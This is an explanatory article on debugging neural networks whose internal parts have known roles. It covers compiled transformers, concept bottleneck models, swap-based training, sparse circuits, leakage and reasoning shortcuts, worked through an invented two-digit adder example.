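# Debugging neural networks whose internal structure is known

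## What it means to know a network's internal structure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by automatic training rather than by a programmer. When a network gives wrong answers, engineers usually train it further, on more or better data, and see whether the answers improve. Some networks, however, have been designed, trained or compiled so that particular internal parts should compute particular things. Knowing a network's structure means knowing what those parts should compute and how they connect. An engineer with this knowledge can look inside the network for the part that went wrong, repair it and check the repair. The internal parts of an ordinary trained network have no assigned roles, because its training involved only inputs and correct outputs.

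### Layers, activations, losses and gradients

The simplest networks are chains of functions. The textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes one as f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), where each function is a layer that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. Each number in the returned list is the activation of one unit. To compute it, the unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input.

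Training needs a measure of error. A loss is a number that says how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a batch of examples. The gradient is the list of that loss's derivatives, one for each weight: how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step, and then does it again, often many thousands of times. To get the derivatives, the computer runs the network forwards, stores the values at every layer, and works backwards from the error at the output.

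Where training measures error matters for debugging. Ordinary training uses a task loss, which measures error only in the final answer. An internal unit is therefore corrected only so far as changing it would improve that answer. If a unit holds an odd value and later layers compensate for it, the gradient there is close to zero and training leaves the value unchanged.

### Wiring and meaning

There are two kinds of knowledge about a network's structure: wiring, or which parts feed into which, and meaning, or what value a part should hold for a given input. It is easy to know one without the other. Engineers nearly always know the wiring, because someone had to write it in code to build the network.

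The same textbook chapter has an example small enough to show the gap in full. The task takes three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. The network has two internal units, h1 and h2. With weights chosen by hand, it looks like this:

h1 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h2 = ReLU(−x + z)
output = sigmoid(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2)

(The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Here h1 is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, and h2 is 1 exactly when x is 0 and z is 1. The output lands within about 0.7% of the right answer, and if it ever went wrong an engineer could find out why in a minute. Gradient descent on the same wiring produced this instead:

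h1 = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h2 = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)

The trained network works about as well as the hand-made one, with a worst error of 1%. Across the eight possible inputs, h1 is practically zero only when x is 0 and z is 1, and h2 is large only when x and y are both 1. So the two units have roughly swapped roles, and h1 now marks its condition by dropping to nearly zero. An engineer who relied on the hand-made network's labels would look for "x and y" in h1 and diagnose a fault that doesn't exist. Another training run might well produce different weights again.

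Knowing what each part of a network is meant to do doesn't guarantee that the part does it. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) studied neural module networks, which turn a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" into a program that finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Each step is a separate trainable module, named for its intended function. One such network judged whether sentences correctly described pairs of images with 71.2% accuracy, half a percentage point below a comparable network without modules. For 536 examples, experts also marked which objects each module should have picked out. The modules scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed objects and false picks. The best possible score, given the image regions the modules could choose from,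 was 0.89.

So the module names described what the designers intended the modules to do, which was not always what they learned to do. Training had rewarded only the final answer, and the counting module in this version had direct access to the image features, so it could do work meant for the finding and filtering modules. Subramanian and colleagues point out that when a network like this gets a question wrong, it is hard to tell which module to blame. A more restricted counting module, word inputs stripped of their surrounding context, and some early training on labelled module outputs together raised the score to 0.47, at 68.7% accuracy. This was a large gain, but the score was still not much more than half of what was attainable.

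Knowing every connection in a system is not enough to understand what its parts do, even when experiments are easy to run. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, as if nobody knew what its parts did. Hobbyists had already reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on a simulated copy and removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 cases all three games failed, and some removals broke just one game. The transistors that affected only one game belong to adders and other simple circuits that one game happens to need and another does not, but a naive reader of the results could conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Although neural networks differ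 from chips in many ways, breaking a part of a network also shows that something depends on that part, but reveals little about what the part should have been computing.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory, but the variable names are missing. A line such as y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

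*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who reverse-engineer networks do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A narrower description is enough for debugging. For each suspect part, it gives a rule for the value that part should hold on any input. This is called an intermediate value because the part computes it on the way to the final answer. Whether the part actually holds that value has to be measured, as the module networks show.

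### An invented example: the adder

The following network is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. It adds two two-digit numbers, and it has three paths, a path being a route along which one part's output influences a later part or the final answer. The units path works out the last digit of the answer. The carry path ends in a single unit, the carry unit, which holds a number c between 0 and 1 and counts as a carry when c exceeds 0.5. The tens path adds the two tens digits and the carry. The network then outputs

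10 × (sum of the tens digits + carry) + units digit.

The network's carry unit should fire when the units digits sum to 10 or more, but it fires only when they sum to 13 or more. Given 27 + 35, the network therefore answers 52 instead of 62.

| Intermediate value for 27 + 35 | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit | 2 | 2 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of tens digits + carry | 6 | 5 |
| Final answer | 62 | 52 |

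There are 100 possible pairs of units digits, and 45 of them need a carry. The network gets 24 of those 45 wrong: nine pairs that sum to 10, eight that sum to 11 and seven that sum to 12. If all pairs are equally common, its overall accuracy is 76%, but it gets all 55 pairs without a carry right and only 21 of the 45 with one.

### Why a wrong answer rarely identifies its cause

If the engineer has only the answer 52, any of three faults could have produced it. The carry unit may have failed to fire, the tens path may have ignored the carry after it fired, or the tens path may have added 2 and 3 to get 4 and then correctly included the carry.

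More wrong answers help narrow down the fault, but they can't always locate it. All 24 are too low by exactly 10, and all involve units digits that sum to 10, 11 or 12, so a general fault in adding tens digits is very unlikely. But a different broken adder would make the same 24 mistakes. Its carry unit works properly, holding 0.6 for sums of 10 to 12 and 0.9 for larger ones, but its tens path responds only to values above 0.8. Testing these sums from the outside cannot distinguish this network from the original, and an engineer who retrained its carry unit would be changing a part that already works.

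The same problem is harder to untangle in larger systems. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a program that captioned photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for things in the picture, a language model composed candidate sentences from the list, and a reranker chose the best sentence. One caption mentioned a blender that was not there. All three stages contributed to the error. The detector had listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. To find out which repairs would help most, the researchers used paid workers to correct one stage's output by hand, fed the corrected version back into the system, and scored the resulting captions. Fixing the detector improved the system by 18%, the language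 model by 3% and the reranker by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

That experiment was possible because the stages passed each other words and sentences, which anybody can read and correct. The stages inside a single network pass lists of numbers, which an engineer can correct only with some idea of what the numbers should be.

It also matters how far an error has travelled before anyone notices it. *SETA* (2026), a method for assigning blame in systems built from several AI components, separates the root cause of a failure from the point where the failure only passed through. In the adder's table, the tens total is wrong even though the tens path correctly added the inputs it received (2 + 3 + 0 = 5).

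A network can also get good results while part of it does nothing useful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes a deliberately flawed 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a shortcut connection that skipped the first half of the layers. The shortcut made the network trainable, and the loss did not reveal a problem. Alain and Bengio then attached a probe to each layer. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. Theirs were linear classifiers trained to predict the digit. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

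### From software debugging to a five-step procedure

That paper introduced the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio compared to a thermometer because it should take a measurement without affecting the model. The broader idea of model debugging comes from software. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes it as using techniques from traditional programming to find out when and where errors occur in a model's architecture, data processing or training.

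Programmers have tools that rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain the fault (fault localisation), shrink a failing input to the smallest one that still fails (delta debugging), or discard every statement that cannot affect a given variable (slicing). *DeepLocalize* (2021) argues that these tools do not carry over to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data as well as from code. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) makes the related point that in deep learning there is often no definite connection between an error and its source. Arguably, part of the difficulty is that a programmer can say what a variable should contain at a given line, but nobody can say what the values inside an ordinary trained network should be. Knowing the network's structure makes it possible to say what they should be, at least for the parts that are known, and every step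 of the procedure below relies on this.

1. State the expected intermediate values. For the adder this means writing down, for each test sum, the units digit, the carry and the tens total, before looking at what the network computed.

2. Find the first wrong one. The engineer reads the values in the order in which the network computes them, directly where a unit holds the value in plain form and through a probe where it is spread over many units. (A probe can find information that the network never uses, so its reading is a lead and not a verdict.) For 27 + 35 the first wrong value is the carry.

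3. Test the suspected path by intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal value during a run to see what the change causes. The most useful sort here is activation replacement: putting in a value recorded from another run or known to be correct. If setting c to 1 turns 52 into 62, the missing carry accounts for the error. In the other broken adder c is already 0.6, and the reading alone would have sent the engineer on to the tens path.

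4. Retrain with an auxiliary penalty, an extra term added to the task loss to make an internal part behave as intended. The adder's penalty would compare c with the correct carry on every training sum, so that the carry unit gets a correction of its own. Reading and correcting are close relatives. Ras and colleagues describe a device called a neural stethoscope, a small side branch attached to a network that predicts whether a tower of blocks will stand. In one mode the branch only measures what information a layer contains. In another its error flows back into the main network and strengthens that information.

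5. Check the repair. The carry should now be right for sums of 10, 11 and 12 that were absent from the retraining data, the 76 pairs of units digits that worked before should still work, and the final answer should still depend on c.

Checking a fix matters because correcting one part of a system can make the system's output worse. In another example from the captioning study, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the list was corrected, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original.

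## Choosing a structure and checking that it holds

The four main ways to get a network whose parts have assigned roles each require something different in advance: a complete program, labels for the intermediate values, a causal model, or a lot of extra computing power. Only compiling a program guarantees that the parts do what their names suggest, and training the compiled network further removes that guarantee.

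### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know what a network's parts compute is to construct its weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and the layers in between, called MLPs, work on each list separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it.

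Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the layers of a transformer. Instructions that change each token's value independently become MLPs, and those that select other tokens and average their values become attention. The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations and determines which values each variable could take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights from a hand-built library and places the blocks in layers so that each runs only after its inputs are ready. It reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

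One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the fraction. An engineer can read the last two directly, without a probe, and know what they mean.

This method requires someone to know the algorithm already and write it in RASP. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. The compiled networks are also larger than they need to be, because every variable has reserved space. To shrink them, the researchers trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left the other weights unchanged. The loss penalised differences from the original network in the final output and at every layer.

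Compressing the letter-counting network from 14 numbers per token to 6 did not make it perform worse. A compressed sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. The original stored each token's target position as a row of zeros with a one in the right place. The compressed version apparently stored it as a single number, so the compiler's label for it was no longer accurate.

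Researchers have since produced more compiled networks to practise on. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a set of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote and another set of 86 programs. The makers of the second set compressed the transformers differently, by training each small network to respond to internal changes as the large one does. This is a strict form of interchange intervention training, which is covered below.

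### Predicting named concepts first

Most tasks have no known program, but people can often name the evidence they would look for. A radiologist grading arthritis checks for bone spurs and narrowed joints, and a birdwatcher looks at wing colour and beak shape. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) builds this evidence into the network. One layer has exactly one unit for each named concept, training pushes those units towards human labels, and everything after that layer receives only their values. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the picture x to the concepts and f maps the concepts to the answer.

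The two halves can learn independently, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training the loss is

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss measures error against the concept labels and λ sets how much that error counts. The second term is an auxiliary penalty. With λ close to zero, the concept units are free to hold whatever helps with the answer.

Koh and colleagues found that the constraint had little effect on accuracy. On 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level severity scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the halves independently raised the error rate to 24.0%. The joint model's concept units got 3.1% of the bird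 attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9.3% wrong.

Labels are the main expense, because every training example needs one for every concept. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This choice considerably affects what the 3.1% means.

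The design does guarantee that the answer depends on the picture only through the concept units. Correcting a concept can therefore correct the answer, which makes these models good candidates for repair. Koh and colleagues point out that a single side route from the picture to the answer would spoil this, because the engineer could no longer change one concept in isolation. A model that predicts attributes and species side by side did better on the birds (16.2% error), but editing its attributes has no effect on the species it predicts.

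### Training on swaps

Interchange intervention training doesn't prescribe which numbers a unit should hold. It prescribes what should happen to the answer when somebody swaps them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a causal model, a small program or diagram that gives the intermediate variables and how the answer depends on them, and assign a group of the network's units to each variable. In training, the computer runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the assigned units' activity from the source run into the base run. It makes the same swap in the causal model and compares the two answers. The loss is

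L(θ) = Σ Loss( C(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; U ← U(s)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s, C is the causal model, N is the network with weights θ, V is the variable, and U is the group of units assigned to it. The arrow means "replace with the value from the other run". This is activation replacement, used here to train a network and not to test it.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to do by hand. A network has to say whether two inputs are both 1:

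h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1, where anything above zero means yes

The network gets all four possible inputs right. In the causal model, h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. If we copy h1 from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), the causal model has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it answers yes. The network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, which gives −0.05, so it answers no.

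When both inputs are 1, the output is only 0.05 above zero, because each unit picks up a little of the other's input through the two weights of 0.05. Without those weights, the network fails on the one input pair that should give yes. A single training step on this swap raised the two main weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512 and adjusted the output weights and the constant. The same swap then gave about +0.13. The step also raised the share of all possible swaps that produced the causal model's answer from 81.25% to 100%, without changing the network's ordinary answers.

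If the loss reaches zero, the network provably responds to every such swap as the causal model would. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, so Geiger and colleagues report the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the causal model's, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. Their largest gain was on a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a square, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test set used digits in positions where they had never appeared in training. An ordinary network scored 99.1% on the training set and 0% on the test set. The test score was still 0% when they added small classifiers that predicted each digit from the assigned units and used the classifiers' errors to train the network, but it rose to 93.9% when they trained the network on swaps.

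To get that result, the researchers had to assign units directly above each digit in an early layer, because layers closer to the output didn't work. They also had to swap digits between positions, not just between pictures. Without the swaps between positions, the test score was 0.09%. On a navigation task with a new direction of travel, swap training scored 0.26% alone and 14.7% when combined with the small classifiers. The method also needs a causal model that can supply the right variable for each training example. For the digits, this meant a table with the correct label of every image.

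### Removing most of the connections

For a language model, nobody can write down the program or list all the concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the structure easy to find after training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a full network and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of other neurons.

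They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their pruning method learns an on/off switch for every node (a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes) to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node stays at its average activity. Among models of equal general ability, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues understood another circuit, which counts brackets, well enough to predict inputs that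 would fool the model.

Sparse training guarantees few connections, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts have any particular meaning. People assign roles to the parts later by inspecting the circuit, which took a researcher about a day for each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand. This gives an engineer a weaker starting point than a compiled program does, because a description of what a part seems to do is only a guess at what it should do.

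Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary models with similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and this was still difficult as of November 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted weights from trained image-recognising transformers. This takes far less compute than training a sparse network, but it did not bring the same benefit. With 70% of the weights gone, the remaining ones fell more clearly into separate clusters, but the circuits for individual image classes, which took up about 15% of the nodes in the original network, became slightly larger. Sparsity seems to help when it is imposed during training.

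Another option is to limit how many neurons fire and leave the weights alone. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire at a time. They had a language model describe each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use that description to guess whether the neuron would fire on new passages. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, against 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for chance. The trade-off also looks milder, since going from 64 active neurons to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. So far, the result covers only very small models and very simple text.

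### When a part carries more than its value

A part can hold the right value and still mislead an engineer. Suppose the adder's carry unit holds a hundredth of the answer's units digit, plus 0.9 if there is a carry. It holds 0.92 for 27 + 35 and 0.09 for 24 + 35. For all 100 pairs of units digits, the value is above 0.5 exactly when there is a carry, but its second decimal also encodes the answer's units digit.

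This is leakage, and later layers can use it. If the output takes its last digit from c, the units path could fail completely and go unnoticed, because the leak is a backup path. Setting c to exactly 1 to test the carry would then change the answer to 27 + 35 from 62 to 60, and the engineer might easily blame the carry path by mistake.

Leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward a network for hiding information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct label for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The second network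 was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because each score also reflected how far an image lay from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance differs from digit to digit.

In that experiment, the concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. Joint training makes the problem worse, because the task loss rewards any useful information that passes through the bottleneck. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. A network that received the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept.

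Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the adder, but it doesn't stop leaks in every model. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the input.

The bird classifiers have this problem on a larger scale. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers only the attributes that human annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Popular concept bottleneck models reach more than 70% on the same birds. A model that relied only on the attributes could still exceed 37.5%, because each photograph had a single annotator and a network may pick up differences of degree that a yes-or-no label misses. But a gap of more than 30 percentage points is a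 lot for those two effects to explain.

Much of the extra accuracy came from letting the concept scores draw on the whole bird. When each score could depend only on a small patch of the picture, a probe's accuracy at predicting the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Adding the task loss raised it to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The majority vote is also part of the problem. The voted labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that matches the voted labels much more often than that, as Koh and colleagues' did, must be recognising the species and then filling in its typical attributes. Even the models given only small patches often predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head. This makes debugging harder, because the model can get "wing colour" right in a photograph where no wing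 is visible, and an engineer looking for a wing detector will not find one.

### When wrong values give right answers

Leakage adds something to the intended value, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the intended value is missing. The term "reasoning shortcut" comes from neuro-symbolic models, in which a network recognises concepts and a fixed set of logical or arithmetical rules turns them into the answer. Right answers don't guarantee that the concepts are right, even though the rules are correct by construction.

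A network can give correct outputs even when its intermediate values are wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a network that reads two handwritten digits and passes them to an adding rule. Suppose the training data contains only the pairs (0, 6) and (2, 8), with the sums 6 and 10. A network that reads the first pair as (3, 3) and the second as (5, 5) gets every sum right, so training on the sums won't correct its misreadings.

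In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the number of such solutions, which counts every way of mapping true concepts to predicted ones that gives the right answer on all the training data. Here, seven ordered pairs of digits add up to 6 and nine add up to 10, so there are 7 × 9 = 63 solutions, of which 62 are wrong. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all 63 would fit it perfectly. If the network also has to predict the product of the digits, only the right pairs and their reversals remain, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 solutions. If somebody labels the 0 and the 2, the sums determine the other two digits, so only the correct solution remains. Extra tasks and a few concept labels are two of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues recommend.

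Experiments confirm that trained models do learn the wrong concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a task based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping true and false in both inputs leaves the answer unchanged. Three kinds of model learned to give good answers, but all had a concept accuracy of 50%. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes more generally that a correct model can't be distinguished from a faulty one by its accuracy on the final labels.

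Confused concepts can cause errors when they are reused in another task. Marconato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it classifies pedestrians as red lights, it still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance that uses the same concepts and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency would drive on towards the pedestrian.

A few labels can greatly improve the concepts a network learns, provided the network uses them well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, on a digit-adding task that is prone to shortcuts. Its concepts scored 4% on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The score rose to 96% when they labelled one image per concept and modified the network to classify each new image by its distance from the labelled ones. On a task with geometric patterns, it rose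 from 25% to 94%. The modification matters because an ordinary network can fit a few labelled images and still use a shortcut for the rest.

### When the circuit comes from the pruning

A circuit found in a weight-sparse transformer can misrepresent how the model works. In February 2026 Drori, then in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained similar models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The main result mostly held up: on two of three tasks the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. But Drori's tests showed that the circuits often did not reflect what the full model was doing, even though they looked sensible.

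In one test, Drori applied the pruning method to a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo ran," and should continue with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori changed the correct continuation to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern no model would have learned from stories. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed only roughly 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few out of the thousands searched. Pruning can apparently produce a behaviour the model never had by choosing which nodes to switch off.

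Some nodes also changed roles. In one full model, a node was positive after men's names and close to zero elsewhere, but in the pruned circuit it was negative after women's names. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended equally to all the words after pruning removed the parts that directed it. Labels taken from the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

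The most worrying result for debugging is that a pruned circuit can fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In the third test, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned using only sentences that mentioned one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model can't have been relying on that trick, because it was right 89% of the time on those sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right word when both people had the same gender.

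Drori thinks this result is little evidence for or against sparse training. He blames the pruning method, which selects small circuits with a low task loss without checking whether they work like the model. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

Some evidence for sparse training now comes from work that doesn't depend on pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from otherwise complete models and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on text the language model had not seen. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and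 about 10% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's ordinary model and 0.4% in another ordinary language model. The difference between sparse and ordinary models therefore looks real, although most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule.

### Checks before debugging starts

The structure is worth testing while the network still seems to work. The obvious test is to compare the value each part holds with the value it should hold, using inputs where a likely substitute would give a different result. A carry unit that responds to any digit above 5 would be right about many sums, but it would fail on 9 + 0 and 5 + 5. Testing the bird example this way requires labels for each individual photograph, and testing Drori's circuits requires sentences with two people of the same gender.

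Next, the engineer can look for leakage by training a probe to predict things the part should not reveal. In the adder, a blind guess at the units digit is right 10% of the time, but a guess based on the true carry is right 19% of the time, because some digits are more common with a carry than without. The baseline is therefore 19%, and only a score above it is a sign of leakage. A probe on the leaky unit with its extra decimal would reach 100%. The engineer can also round c to exactly 0 or 1. If the final answers get worse, some later part was using the decimals.

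Information may also bypass the named parts. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this in concept embedding models, a later design in which each concept has a list of numbers as well as a score. They predicted the species from the concept scores alone and compared the result with the full model's. With labels for individual photographs, the full model was right 67.5% of the time and the scores alone gave 52.2%, so a good part of the model's accuracy didn't come from the scores that a person would inspect. Another test is to blur the relevant part of the bird. This lowered the models' concept scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

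Swaps test the wiring and the meaning together. In the leaky adder, copying c from 27 + 35 into 21 + 34 should turn 55 into 65, since c is supposed to hold only the carry. The result is 62 because copying c also copies the units digit. The swaps should include unfamiliar combinations, because the ordinary network in Geiger and colleagues' digit puzzle got 88.8% of swaps right on training data but 20.6% on the test.

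A circuit found by pruning needs its own checks. Drori's nonsense task is a good control, because if a method finds a neat circuit for nonsense, the neatness of its other circuits isn't evidence that they are right. It also helps to run the search several times and to compare each node's activity in the circuit and in the full model. Zhang's search required the circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. It also limited a rescaling step that can amplify the few remaining nodes until they make up for the missing ones. Drori had found that this amplification makes circuits look much smaller than they are. Zhang compared circuits from different models only at sizes where the circuits matched their respective models equally well.

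A failed check doesn't always rule a network out. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is in the bird example. But the engineer should then stop treating the part that failed as known, and either retrain it or leave it out of the list of expected values. The same checks have to be repeated after any further training, as they did for Tracr's sorting network.

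## Finding the first wrong intermediate value

Once an engineer has reason to trust a network's structure, they can trace a wrong answer to the earliest intermediate value that differs from what it should be. The repair should start there. Comparing the values is easy, but it is harder to be sure that a reading reflects what the network computed, because a probe can sometimes compute the right value even if the network didn't.

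### Sorting the failures

The failing inputs often suggest which intermediate value might be wrong before anyone looks inside the network, as the adder's 24 failures did. The size of the errors can also help. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained to multiply, reports that the model's wrong digits are off by one, as they would be if a carry were one too high or too low.

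Failures on long inputs are harder to diagnose because more steps could have gone wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tests a simple account of how language models fail at long additions. In this account, the language model fails independently, with probability p, at each of certain error-prone carries, which occur in about 20% of columns. A problem with n of these carries is then solved correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5% and n is 15, more than half of the answers are wrong. It therefore helps to count failures per step rather than per problem, and to start with short inputs that contain only one suspect step.

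### Reading in order of computation

The engineer now runs the adder on all 100 pairs of units digits and compares each intermediate value with its expected value, in the order the network computes them. The table shows for how many pairs the two values agree.

| Intermediate value | All 100 pairs | The 45 that need a carry | The 55 that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Carry | 76 | 21 | 55 |
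| Sum of tens digits + carry | 76 | 21 | 55 |

The units digit is always right but the carry is not, so the engineer stops at the carry. Overall agreement of 76% can hide the fault, because a carry unit that never fired would still score 55%. If only 10 of the 100 test sums needed a carry, it would score 90%. The fault is clearer among the pairs that need a carry, where agreement is 47%, and clearest for sums of 10 to 12, where it is zero.

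*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a language model that adds three numbers. It tests whether a probe can read the sum of the digits in one column, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The results suggest that the model usually still has the correct column sum when its answer is wrong, and that the carry is the main source of error. Without the equal split, the many correct answers could have hidden what happens in the wrong ones.

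The adder's tens total is wrong for the same 24 pairs, but only because it includes the wrong carry. So the engineer looks for a wrong value whose inputs are all right. Programmers have used this rule since the 1980s, under the name algorithmic or declarative debugging. *Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013) notes that every finite tree of steps with a wrong result contains at least one such step. If a wrong value has a wrong input, the engineer moves back to that input and checks again. The search has to end because the computation has a beginning.

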